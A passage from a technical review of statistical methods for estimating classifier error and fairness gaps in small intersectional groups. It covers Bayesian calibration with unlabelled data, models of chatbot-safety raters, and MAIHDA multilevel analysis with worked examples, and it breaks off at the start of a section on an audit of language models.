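The tests covered six datasets and four types of classifier. Each comparison was between two groups on one attribute (gender, race or age), so none was intersectional. The researchers treated the gap in the full test set as the true gap and measured each estimate's average distance from it over 100 random sets of labels. The table shows some of the errors, in percentage points, when the neural network's accuracy gap was estimated with 10 labels. The middle column comes from a simple Bayesian model that uses only the labelled cases, without pooling.

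| Data and attribute | Raw rates | Bayesian, labels only | With unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Adult, race | 16.5 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Bank, age | 15.9 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| German credit, age | 34.6 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS, gender | 33.7 | 21.6 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 31.5 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| Ricci, race | 23.5 | 17.7 | 14.6 |

The method did worst on the Ricci data, which record promotion decisions. That test set has only 40 people, so there were 30 unlabelled cases to add. The benefit of unlabelled data also shrinks as labels accumulate. With 1,000 labels from Adult, the error for gender was 1.9 points without the unlabelled data and 1.6 points with them.

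*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the method on emergency and hospital records from the Boston area, with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. The method's errors were 33 to 45 percent as large as those from labelled data alone, depending on whether the groups were defined by sex, race or age. Errors from the paper's own method, which learns from the scores of several classifiers at once, were 19 to 42 percent as large. Again, no group combined two attributes.

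The hierarchy contributed less than the unlabelled data. When Ji and colleagues fitted each group's curve separately, the errors were usually about the same as with the hierarchical model, and for race in Adult they were often slightly smaller. But separate curves occasionally produced very large errors, and the benefit of partial pooling here was to prevent them. With 40 labels, the average error in estimating the gender gap in a naive Bayes classifier's predictions of violent reoffending was 30.9 points with separate curves, 6.9 with the hierarchical model and 12.4 without unlabelled data.

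With so few labels, the prior also matters a great deal. For the neural network and race in Adult, multiplying the spreads in the priors by ten raised the error with 10 labels from about 3 points to 10.4. Dividing them by ten, which means trusting the classifier's scores almost completely, lowered it to 2.6. Most of the accuracy with 10 labels therefore came from assuming that the classifier was nearly calibrated. That assumption was reasonable in these tests because the researchers had trained the classifiers on data from the same source. It is riskier when a hospital or court applies a commercial program to a new population.

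### When the calibration curve has the wrong shape

Ji and colleagues proved that the error in the expected accuracy gap is at most the sum of the average calibration errors in the two groups. If the fitted curve is off by 3 points on average for women and 2 points for men, the estimated gap is off by no more than 5 points. More labels reduce the part of this error that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. The researchers found that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew, and they thought the curve's shape was the likely reason.

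Gao and Gronsbell studied this problem in simulations with two groups. The three-parameter curve is exactly right if the scores of positive and negative cases each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1. This was true in their first scenario, and the method was the most precise of those they tested. In the second, each group's scores were a mixture of two beta distributions because they also depended on another characteristic, and the method substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates. Its 95 percent intervals, which Gao and Gronsbell calculated from standard errors instead of posterior draws, contained the true gap about 70 percent of the time with 400 labels and less than 40 percent of the time with 1,000.

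Their own method, Infairness, also predicts the missing labels, but with a more flexible regression that includes the classifier's decision as an input. Fitting this regression makes the predicted and actual labels agree on average within each group, both among flagged members and among unflagged members. The estimated gap therefore approaches the true one even if the regression has the wrong shape. Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps by at least 43.5 percent, compared with using labels alone, in an audit of a program that detects depression from discharge summaries, with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients.

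Infairness fits each group separately and needs a reasonable number of labels in each. Even in the smallest simulation, the smaller group had around 40 labels, and groups in an intersectional audit would often have fewer.

Ji and colleagues suggest extending their hierarchical model to intersectional groups, which would only require a curve for each combination of attributes. But with 10 labels and 32 groups, at least 22 groups would have no labels. Their curves would come entirely from the shared distribution, so any estimated difference between them would depend on their scores alone. Suppose everyone in two unlabelled groups has a score of 0.8, but 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other are truly positive. The model would estimate the same accuracy for both, although the true accuracies differ by 20 points. Unlabelled data improve the estimates when scores are informative,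 but without labels the model can miss biased scores, which an audit is supposed to detect.

### Choosing which groups to label

An auditor with money for more labels can spend it on the groups that need them. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) does this by modeling the classifier's accuracy as a function of all the attributes, the "surface" of the title. It uses a Gaussian process, a model in which similar combinations of attributes tend to have similar accuracies. The Gaussian process moves the estimate for a small group toward the estimates for similar groups, such as those that differ on only one attribute, rather than toward the small group's additive prediction. It learns from the data which combinations count as similar.

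The method repeatedly picks the combination whose accuracy is most uncertain and labels another example from it. This works only if the model estimates that uncertainty well. The first version gave similar uncertainty to combinations with very different numbers of labels, and its choices were often worse than those of a method that treated every combination separately. Piratla and colleagues therefore added a term that ties the uncertainty to the number of labels. For combinations with fewer than five labels, they also added data from the three nearest neighbours.

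One test used classifiers that predict the gender of celebrities from photographs. Twelve yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is young or wears glasses, gave 4,096 combinations. For one classifier, the full method had a squared error 9 percent lower than separate estimates when both used 2,000 randomly chosen labels, fewer than half the number of combinations. The error was 23 percent lower for the 50 combinations on which that classifier was least accurate. When the method also selected the labels, it usually reduced the error faster than the alternatives.

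Separate estimates were a weak baseline, since on three of the study's four classifiers they did worse than assigning the overall accuracy to every combination. The tests also left out combinations with fewer than five examples, because their true accuracy was unknown.

### When the reference label is itself biased

All these methods try to recover the label the auditor would have obtained with more time and money, but that label may be a poor measure of what matters. Gao and Gronsbell recount Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of a commercial system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The system predicted the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients because of unequal access to treatment, so the system selected too few Black patients.

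An audit that used cost as its reference label could have missed this. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 30 of 100 white patients are seriously ill, but only 20 of the ill Black patients have high costs, while all 30 of the ill white patients do. A program that selects exactly the high-cost patients makes no errors when cost is the label, but it misses a third of the ill Black patients and none of the ill white ones. Calibrating the scores would not help, because the auditor would calibrate them to cost.

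In that example, most people would accept illness as a better label, but some tasks have no such agreed label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, analysed 101,286 ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. The intersectional groups in this study are groups of raters rather than of people whom a classifier judges.

The data cover 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 raters in the United States and India judged each conversation. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a preprint by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), explains how the team combined each rater's answers to 16 or more questions about a reply. The overall rating was "unsafe" if any answer was "unsafe", "unsure" if no answer was "unsafe" but at least one was "unsure", and "safe" otherwise.

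In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Seventy percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters.

### Modelling raters and conversations together

The 101,286 ratings are not independent, because raters differ in strictness and conversations differ in severity. Each rater judged many conversations and each conversation had many raters, so the ratings do not form a simple hierarchy like pupils within schools. Homan and colleagues therefore used crossed random effects. Their model gives each rater a level of strictness and each conversation a level of severity, with each set drawn from its own normal distribution.

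Safe, unsure and unsafe are ordered categories, but the distance from safe to unsure need not equal the distance from unsure to unsafe. The model assumes that each rating reflects an underlying degree of perceived danger:

danger = demographic effects + rater effect + conversation effect + Normal(0, 1)

In this ordered probit model, the rater answers "safe" if the danger is below a first threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a second, and "unsure" if it is in between. The estimated thresholds were 1.11 and 1.36, so a typical white man with a college degree, rating a typical conversation from the first batch, would answer "unsafe" 8.7 percent of the time, "unsure" 4.7 percent of the time, and "safe" otherwise.

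The figures in the preprint imply large random effects, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between raters with the same demographic profile and about 0.9 between conversations. The number of raters therefore limits the precision of any demographic comparison. If the 24 East Asian and 48 white raters were evenly split by gender, individual differences in strictness alone would give the interaction between race and gender a standard error of about 0.4, however many conversations each rater judged. Treating the ratings as independent would be the same mistake as treating audio clips from one speaker as independent.

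### Do the intersectional terms improve the model?

Homan and colleagues compared a model in which race, gender, age and education had separate effects with an intersectional model, in which the effects of the other attributes could differ by race. They scored each model by adding up the log probability it gave each rating when fitted without that rating. The total was −47,374 for the separate-effects model and −47,349 for the intersectional model. The intersectional model did better, but it raised the probability of a typical rating by only about 0.03 percent. The researchers concluded that the two models had "roughly the same predictive power".

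This test is not well suited to detecting intersectional effects. Each rater supplied about 400 ratings, so when one is left out, both models can learn how strict the rater is from the rest, and the rater's race and gender add little. Leaving out all of one rater's ratings at a time would have tested whether race and gender help predict a new rater's ratings.

The table shows some of the intersectional model's effects on the scale of perceived danger. White men are the reference group, so the effects of race apply to men and the effect of gender applies to white raters. Each interaction is the difference between the effect of being a woman in that racial group and its effect among white raters.

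| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.59 |
| East Asian | −0.01 | −0.72 to 0.68 |
| South Asian | 0.23 | −0.21 to 0.67 |
| Black | −0.19 | −0.73 to 0.36 |
| East Asian and woman (interaction) | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| South Asian and woman (interaction) | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| Black and woman (interaction) | −0.24 | −0.95 to 0.45 |
| Age (linear trend) | −0.43 | −0.60 to −0.26 |

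The separate effects alone predict that East Asian women would call a typical conversation in the first batch unsafe about 12 percent of the time. Including the interaction lowers that prediction to below 3 percent. For South Asian women, it raises the prediction from about 18 percent to 33 percent. The age trend is that older raters called fewer conversations unsafe. One passage in the paper reverses this trend, but the paper's table, figure and discussion all show it in the direction given here.

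The evidence that race and gender together have strong effects is weaker than Homan and colleagues suggest. Of the seven interactions between being a woman and a racial category, only the one for East Asian women has an interval that excludes zero. If none of the seven were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 30 percent. Their model is hierarchical for raters and conversations but not for intersectional groups, so unlike the model of Foulds and colleagues, it does not pull extreme interactions toward zero. Most of the South Asian raters lived in India, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ethnicity from that of country.

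The result for education is even weaker. The paper reports that Indigenous raters without education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. There were only ten Indigenous raters, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The 3.12 is also not a ratio of probabilities or odds, because it is an exponentiated probit coefficient. The evidence that Indigenous raters react more to severe content is somewhat better. In the preprint, their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for content that experts considered benign to 53 percent for extreme content, compared with a rise of 11 percentage points for white raters.

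### Whose label counts

An auditor who tests a safety filter against such ratings needs a single label for each reply, and often uses the majority vote. In the lynching example, that label depends on who is in the rater pool. With only Black and white raters and the percentages above, 43 percent of ratings would be "unsafe" in a pool that is 80 percent white, compared with 53 percent in an evenly divided pool. The majority label changes to "unsafe" when the white share drops below about 59 percent. An audit would therefore count letting the reply through as correct if it used the first pool and as an error if it used the second.

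An error rate can depend on whose labels are treated as true. Suppose most raters in group A consider 300 of 1,000 replies unsafe, and most raters in group B consider the same 300 and another 100 unsafe. If the filter blocks exactly the 300, its false negative rate is zero by A's labels and 25 percent by B's. A hierarchical model fitted to A's labels would estimate a rate close to zero, and more data would narrow the interval around it. Pooling reduces the noise in estimated error rates, but it does not show which disagreements with the filter are errors.

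A hierarchical model of the ratings can at least show where the groups disagree. To show this for individual replies, it would have to let the gap between groups vary by conversation. Homan and colleagues mention such a model, but in the models they report, each conversation has one effect that is the same for all raters. In the batch that contained the lynching example, their model puts Black men 0.34 above white men in perceived danger, and Black women 0.10 above white women. The raw percentages for that reply correspond to a gap of about 0.9, so the model captures the average disagreement but leaves out much of what made this reply different.

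Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting diverse raters, recording their demographics, and having more people rate each reply, even if each person rates fewer. An auditor with such data could calculate the filter's error rates separately against each rater group's labels and publish them side by side. This would further divide data that are already sparse. With eight racial categories and two genders among both raters and users, there would be 256 pairs of rater group and user group.

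## Separating additive from interaction effects: student reading scores and the MAIHDA method

Homan and colleagues estimated each interaction between race and gender separately. MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) instead treats the interactions of all groups as draws from one distribution. Clare Evans proposed this use of hierarchical models in 2015, and social epidemiologists have since applied it mainly to health. The method divides the differences between intersectional groups into the part that the separate effects of each attribute can explain and the remainder.

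Keller and colleagues (2023) used MAIHDA to analyse school students' reading scores. The same method works for a classifier's decisions or errors, although this example involves no classifier. *The Statistical Advantages of MAIHDA for Estimating Intersectional Inequalities* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used the study's results to examine when the method is more accurate than raw averages.

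### Two models of the same scores

The data come from 5,451 German 15-year-olds who took the 2018 PISA test, an international comparison of school systems. Their average reading score was 498, with a standard deviation of 106. Keller and colleagues grouped the students by gender, immigrant status, parents' education (with or without a university entrance certificate) and parents' occupational status (five levels). This gave 40 groups of 3 to 512 students.

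Model 1 contains only group effects. For student i in group j,

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ₁²)

eᵢⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here μ is the overall average, uⱼ is the difference between the group's true average and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the difference between the student's score and the group's true average. This is the simplest hierarchical model, applied to a score instead of a count of errors.

Model 2 adds the attributes:

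yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖxₖⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ₂²)

The sum β₀ + Σₖ βₖxₖⱼ is the group's additive prediction, so uⱼ is now its interaction effect. In the German data, the starting point of 468 is the prediction for native girls whose parents have no certificate and low-status jobs. The prediction is 26 points lower for boys and 43 lower for immigrants. It is 30 points higher for students if their parents have a certificate and 63 higher if their parents have high-status jobs. For native boys whose parents have high-status jobs but no certificate, the additive prediction is 468 − 26 + 63 = 505.

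The two models gave these variances:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups (τ²) | 1,698 | 144 |
| Within groups (σ²) | 9,012 | 9,021 |

The variance partition coefficient (VPC) is the share of all variation that lies between groups:

VPC = τ₁² / (τ₁² + σ²) = 1,698 / (1,698 + 9,012) = 15.9%

It is also the correlation between the scores of two students picked at random from the same group. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the share of the between-group variance that disappears when the attributes enter the model:

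PCV = (τ₁² − τ₂²) / τ₁² = (1,698 − 144) / 1,698 = 91.5%

Keller and colleagues report 91.2 percent, and the small difference may come from averaging over posterior draws. The true group averages have a standard deviation of 41 points, and the interactions have a standard deviation of 12 points. So most of the inequality in reading scores follows a consistent pattern. For instance, immigrants score lower at every level of parental education.

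These values are fairly typical. According to Leckie and colleagues, the VPC is between 1 and 20 percent and the PCV between 60 and 95 percent in most applications. In *Sociodemographic inequalities in student achievement*, Prior, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied 144 groups of London students at ages 11 and 16 and found mostly additive differences at both ages.

### Pooling toward two different targets

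Six of the German groups had fewer than 20 students, all with parents who lacked the certificate but had fairly high-status jobs. The table shows the two models' estimates of each group's average score. The raw averages are approximate because Leckie and colleagues calculated them backwards from the published estimates.

| Group | Students | Raw average | Model 1 | Additive prediction | Model 2 |
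|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant girls, middle-to-high status | 9 | 446 | 459 | 479 | 475 |
| Native girls, high status | 8 | 536 | 512 | 531 | 532 |
| Immigrant girls, high status | 3 | 412 | 456 | 489 | 485 |
| Immigrant boys, middle-to-high status | 11 | 471 | 473 | 453 | 456 |
| Native boys, high status | 14 | 463 | 468 | 505 | 497 |
| Immigrant boys, high status | 3 | 362 | 438 | 463 | 458 |

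Model 1 moves every estimate toward 478, its overall average. For the eight native girls this is probably a mistake, since girls, natives and children of high-status parents all tend to score well. Model 2 leaves their estimate almost unchanged because the raw average is already close to the additive prediction.

Model 2 also pools more strongly. For the 14 native boys, the raw average has a weight of 73 percent in Model 1 but only 18 percent in Model 2, because τ₂² is much smaller than τ₁². Their raw average is 42 points below the additive prediction, but Model 2 estimates an interaction of only −8 points.

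Researchers usually flag an interaction if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. If the variances and the additive prediction are known exactly, a group whose raw average has weight w is flagged only when that average is at least 1.96/√w standard errors from the prediction. That distance is about 116 points for a group of 14 students, which is more than the standard deviation of the whole test, and about 9 points for a group of 512. Keller and colleagues found six interactions of 10 points or more, but only one was statistically significant. It was for native girls with highly educated, high-status parents, who already had the highest additive prediction and scored about 15 points above it.

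### From reading scores to a classifier's errors

To audit a classifier, an auditor replaces the reading score with a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the classifier approved a person or made an error. Model 2 then has the same form as the hierarchical logistic regression that Foulds and colleagues fitted to the COMPAS data, with both the additive prediction and the group effect in log odds. Model 1 leaves out the attributes. Because everyone in a group has the same attributes, the auditor needs only one row of data per group. Evans and colleagues reduce their 33,000 simulated people to 384 rows this way without changing the results.

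A logistic model has no σ² to put in the VPC. The most common solution is to imagine that a continuous hidden score lies behind each yes or no, which is "yes" whenever the score is above a threshold. If the random part of this score follows the standard logistic distribution, its variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, and

VPC = τ₁² / (τ₁² + π²/3)

The formula for the PCV is the same for a yes/no outcome. In the simulated diabetes data of Evans and colleagues, τ₁² was 0.39 and τ₂² was 0.03, so the VPC was about 11 percent and the PCV about 92 percent. The calculation would be the same if the outcome were a classifier's error.

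Since π²/3 is constant, the logistic VPC depends only on τ₁². For an audit, τ₁ may be more useful because it converts directly into a range of error rates. If the typical error rate is 10 percent and τ₁ is 0.5, about 95 percent of groups have error rates between 4 and 23 percent. The VPC in that case is 7 percent, which makes the same variation sound much less serious.

### How much accuracy Model 2 adds

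Leckie and colleagues derived the accuracy of each estimate from formulas instead of simulations, on the assumption that Model 2 is true and its variances are known. For a group of n people whose raw average has weight w, and whose true average is d away from the pooling target,

expected squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²d²

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the bias from pooling. For the raw average, w is 1 and the bias is zero. The table shows the results for many groups of 10 people, with a total variance of 1, a VPC of 15 percent and a PCV of 90 percent.

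| | Raw average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the raw average | 1 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Variance across groups (true value 0.150) | 0.235 | 0.096 | 0.137 |
| Correlation with the true averages | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average squared error | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.013 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, the typical error would be 29 points for raw averages, 23 for Model 1 and 11 for Model 2. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the additive prediction as the target. Model 2 improves most on raw averages when groups are small, differ modestly and follow a mostly additive pattern. With large groups, all three methods produce nearly the same estimates.

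The formula also shows that, in this example, pooling makes Model 2 less accurate than the raw average for any group whose true average is more than 34 points from its additive prediction. Interactions have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so if they follow a normal distribution, about one group in 180 would be that far from its prediction. If a group's true average were 50 points from the prediction, the typical error would be about 43 points with Model 2 and 29 with the raw average. Leckie and colleagues accept that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about overall accuracy may prefer raw averages.

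They also tested a case where the true pattern includes a large interaction between two attributes. Model 2's squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.013 for a model that included the interaction explicitly and 0.085 for raw averages. However, this is a mild test because the interaction affected a quarter of all groups and the additive effects absorbed most of it, so the additive predictions were off by only 6 points on the 100-point scale. The result is little evidence of how well Model 2 would work for a classifier that treats one small group very differently from all the others.

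### Simulation studies

In practice, researchers must estimate the variances too. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) simulated data that mostly contained no interactions and counted how often each method wrongly found one. According to Leckie and colleagues, Model 2 gave fewer false positives than Model 1 or raw averages. One would expect this from the 1.96/√w rule, under which smaller groups need more evidence.

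Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) compared MAIHDA with six other methods, including regression with interaction terms and several kinds of decision tree, in two simulation studies of health outcomes. Some groups were small, averaging about 10 people. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024) report in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* that no method was more accurate than MAIHDA for yes-or-no outcomes. For continuous outcomes, random forests, which average many decision trees, were generally the most robust, but MAIHDA was recommended at every sample size.

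Van Dusen and colleagues based their own simulation on the physics test scores of 5,955 American college students. They divided the students into 20 groups by race (five categories), gender (two categories) and whether their parents had a degree. They took each group's actual average as its true score, and these ranged from 28 to 49 out of 100. They then generated 1,000 datasets at each of three sizes, with a standard deviation of 20 points within groups and 10 points between courses. They compared MAIHDA with a regression that has a separate coefficient for every interaction and so does no pooling across groups. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true scores, in points.

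| Students in sample | Average group size | Separate coefficients | MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

MAIHDA was more accurate in 56 of the 60 combinations of group and sample size. Accuracy improved most for the smallest groups. Samples of 500 included, on average, fewer than 4 Black women whose parents had no degree, and MAIHDA reduced the error in that group's estimated score from 9.3 to 4.9 points. At that sample size, its estimates for groups of 5 were about as accurate as the regression's for groups of 20.

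The same group also illustrates a drawback of pooling. These women's true score was above their additive prediction, so MAIHDA tended to underestimate it when there was little data. Across all groups with a single member, which were mostly of this kind, the estimates were on average 2.9 points too low in samples of 500. Pooling can also make estimates less accurate for groups that are not tiny. Samples of 5,000 included an average of 64 White Hispanic women whose parents had no degree, yet MAIHDA's error for them was 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the regression.

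The model can be fitted by maximum likelihood or with a full Bayesian analysis. Maximum likelihood is faster, but it treats the estimated variances as exact. Leckie and colleagues expect this to make intervals too narrow and produce false findings of interaction, so they prefer Bayesian methods. Mahendran and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the two and chose maximum likelihood. They may well be right with 384 groups, but an audit with 20 groups contains much less information about τ₂.

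### Harm that the summary statistics hide

Average outcomes can differ substantially between groups even when the VPC is low. Evans and colleagues cite a study of birthweight in which the VPC was 2.9 percent for single births and 3.1 percent for twins. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest predicted averages was 388 grams for single births and 435 grams for twins. Birthweight varies for many reasons within every group, which makes the between-group share of the variance small. In Evans and colleagues' simulated diabetes data, the VPC was 11 percent, and predicted rates ranged from 4.9 percent in one group to 40.5 percent in another.

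Epidemiologists use the VPC partly to avoid labelling everyone in a group as high-risk. *Precision public health*, a study of opioid prescriptions in Sweden, warns that group membership can be a poor guide to individual outcomes even when average risks differ greatly between groups. This is a good reason not to guess from someone's race and gender whether a classifier has misjudged them, but it doesn't justify tolerating a classifier that makes twice as many errors on one group as on another.

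A single group can have a much higher error rate than the rest and barely change the VPC or the PCV. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10 percent in 383 groups and 50 percent in one. The variance of the log odds across all 384 groups is 0.0125, so the VPC is about 0.4 percent. If the attributes also had additive effects with a variance of 0.39, the PCV would be about 97 percent.

Evans and colleagues recommend checking individual groups for significant interactions as well as examining the summary statistics. This check works if the affected group is large. If τ₂² is 0.0125 and the additive prediction is 10 percent, a group of 24 people with 12 errors receives an estimate of about 11 percent, while a group of 1,000 with 500 errors receives about 37 percent. An auditor would notice the second group but probably not the first, so it is safer to publish the raw counts next to the estimates.

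An inequality with a high PCV can also be harmful, because the PCV describes the pattern of a disparity, not its size. In the purely additive example, where selection rates fall from 80 percent for white men to 20 percent for Black women, the attributes explain all the differences, in log odds as well as in percentage points. They explain none of the differences in the fairness gerrymandering example, yet both classifiers have the same differential fairness.

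Both statistics also depend on which attributes the researcher chooses. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, analysed a survey of more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations. Eight attributes gave 255 ways of defining the groups. For the same outcome, the VPC of Model 1 was 21 percent when groups were defined by ethnic minority status and disability, but 1 percent when they were defined by sexual orientation and whether people were domestic or international.

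In some of Humbert's results, adding the attributes to the model raised the VPC. For the six groups defined by gender identity and trans status, it went from 5 to 10 percent. Under the logistic formula, τ² therefore roughly doubled and the PCV was about −110 percent, although the PCV is supposed to lie between 0 and 100. The likely reason is that six groups provide little information about the variance of the interactions once the model has estimated an intercept and three attribute effects from them.

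### Does a group effect measure intersectionality?

The sharpest disagreement about MAIHDA is over what uⱼ means in Model 2. *A quantitative approach to the intersectional study of mental health inequalities*, a study of young adults in the UK, calls it the "intersectional effect", meaning what is unique to a particular intersection. According to Van Dusen and colleagues, Lizotte and colleagues (2020) objected that the attribute coefficients were not the overall averages researchers took them for, and that the leftover group terms were not intersectional effects.

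*Understanding unequal ageing* (Holman and Walker, 2020) describes a study of referrals for cardiac catheterisation, a heart procedure. The study estimated separate effects of race and gender, and concluded that doctors were less likely to refer women and Black patients. A model with an interaction between race and gender showed that Black women were the only group with lower odds of referral.

Suppose a classifier behaves the same way. It selects 60 percent of the people in each of three groups but only 20 percent of Black women, and all four groups are large and equal in size.

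| | Selection rate | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| White women | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Black men | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| Black women | 20% | 30% | −10 points |

The bias affects only Black women, yet the interactions are equally large in all four groups. Someone who read each interaction as the effect unique to that intersection would conclude that the classifier singles out white men as much as Black women. For the same rates, an ordinary regression with white men as the reference group would give no effect of race, no effect of gender and an interaction of −40 points for Black women. With Black women as the reference group, it would assign the −40 points to white men. The data alone do not determine which of these descriptions is right.

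This problem shrinks as the number of groups grows. When all J groups count equally and the model has p coefficients, including the intercept, a single unusual group keeps a share 1 − p/J of its departure as an interaction, before any pooling. With 4 groups and 3 coefficients, the share is 25 percent, which is why 40 points became 10. It is 80 percent for the 40 groups of German students and 97 percent for the 384 groups of Evans and colleagues. Lizotte's objection is therefore strongest for small audits of race and gender. Van Dusen and colleagues cite advice to use MAIHDA only with at least 20 groups, which this calculation supports.

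Evans and colleagues answered in 2020 that the coefficients are precision-weighted averages, as in any hierarchical model. Each group's weight is proportional to 1/(τ² + σ²/nⱼ). In Model 1 of the reading data, the group of 512 students has less than three times the weight of a group of 3, which is why the model's overall average is 478 while the average student scored 498. In Model 2, where τ² is smaller, the large group has about 19 times the weight of the small one.

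The reply explains what the coefficients are, but it also means that the division between additive effects and interactions depends on group sizes. If the sample contained very few Black women, the coefficients would come almost entirely from the other three groups, all with selection rates of 60 percent. The additive prediction for Black women would then be close to 60 percent, instead of the 30 percent predicted from a balanced sample. If their raw rate were 20 percent, an auditor would describe the same classifier's disparity mainly as a departure from additivity in the first sample and mainly as separate effects of race and gender in the balanced one.

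Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, object on different grounds. They argue that a neighbourhood is a context that exists apart from its residents, while a group such as poor Black women is only a combination of individual attributes. In their view, MAIHDA enters the same attributes twice, once as separate variables and once as groups, so the model is misspecified. They recommend ordinary regressions with interactions or with a coefficient for each group. Defenders of MAIHDA published a response the same year. Prior and colleagues had already argued that treating groups as contexts keeps attention on social structures and helps avoid blaming individuals for unequal outcomes.

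The argument about duplication is a weak criticism of the estimates. An ordinary regression could not estimate unrestricted coefficients for the attributes and for every group at once, because many combinations of values would fit equally well. Model 2 can, because it assumes that the group effects are centred on zero and no larger than needed to fit the data. Leckie and colleagues point out that this is a form of regularised regression, like the lasso that Herlihy and colleagues used. The model's predictions are the same whether or not one considers the groups to be social contexts. The regressions that Wilkes and Karimi prefer give raw group averages when they include every interaction, and these averages were less accurate for small groups in the simulations.

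Their argument is stronger against the interpretation. The model does not show that a group effect comes from a shared social experience. In an audit, the effect could come from too few training examples, a badly measured input or a threshold that happens to fall in the middle of one group's scores. Lizotte himself co-authored the later simulations that recommended MAIHDA, so one can trust the estimated averages and still doubt what the interactions mean.

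### Interactions can change sign with the scale

The choice between percentage points and log odds can change the direction of an interaction as well as its size. Holman and Walker caution that interaction terms mean different things in linear and logistic models. Suppose a classifier's error rate is 2 percent for white men and 6 percent for both white women and Black men. The expected rate for Black women depends on the scale:

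| Scale on which effects add up | Expected rate for Black women |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10% |
| Log odds | 16.6% |
| Log probability | 18% |

If their actual rate is 13 percent, Black women fare worse than expected in percentage points but better than expected in log odds. A linear MAIHDA would therefore estimate a positive interaction for them, and a logistic one would estimate a negative interaction. Differential fairness uses the third scale, ratios of probabilities.

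To make logistic results easier to read, Evans and colleagues calculate each group's predicted probability with and without uⱼ and report the difference. This conversion is informative because an interaction of 0.5 in log odds raises a rate of 2 percent to 3.3 percent, but a rate of 50 percent to 62 percent. The result still depends on the scale of the model, however. If uⱼ is zero, the converted interaction is also zero, even where the rates would show an interaction in percentage points. In the example, an error rate of 16.6 percent for Black women would count as additive, although it is 6.6 points higher than an additive model in percentage points would predict.

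Percentage points have the advantage of converting directly into numbers of people. An extra 6.6 points means 66 more errors per 1,000 Black women, whatever model the auditor uses. An auditor can still fit the model in log odds, convert each posterior draw into group rates, and calculate the interactions in percentage points from those rates.

Some interactions are present on every scale that preserves the order of the rates. In the gerrymandering example, being a woman lowers the chance of selection for Black people and raises it for white people, and no such scale can make those two effects equal. When an effect has the same direction in every group and only its size differs, as in the error rates of 2, 6, 6 and 13 percent, the auditor needs to state the scale when claiming an interaction.

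## Language models judging Indian personas

Users of MAIHDA usually report an interaction when its 95 percent interval excludes zero. Nobody knows which interactions exist in real data, so it is hard to check how often these findings are right. George Rahul, Ronit Jalihal and colleagues planted known interactions in artificial data for *LLM GerryMandering*, their November 2026 audit of 14 language models. MAIHDA found about as many of these interactions as their own method but produced far more false positives, although the comparison was not entirely fair to MAIHDA.

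### Ten thousand fictional people

Rahul and colleagues generated short descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indians. Each description sets the person in an everyday scene, such as a ferry landing, and has one sentence for each of six attributes: gender identity (three values), age (five), sexual orientation (four), socioeconomic status (six), religion (six), and caste or community (31). A language model reads the description and predicts how the person would answer 82 items from five psychological questionnaires. For example, it responds to "This person is the life of the party" with a number from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed the answers item by item and also combined them into nine trait scores, including extraversion, anxiety and depression.

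Even without the combinations of caste and religion that the dataset excludes, the six attributes allow 13,680 full intersectional groups, more than the number of personas. The audit therefore covers pairs of values, such as Muslim women or elderly Hindus. Of the 971 possible pairs, the researchers kept 738. They left out pairs of caste with religion, because they had not assigned those two attributes independently, and 47 pairs of caste with socioeconomic status that had fewer than 50 personas.

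### Worse than each attribute alone

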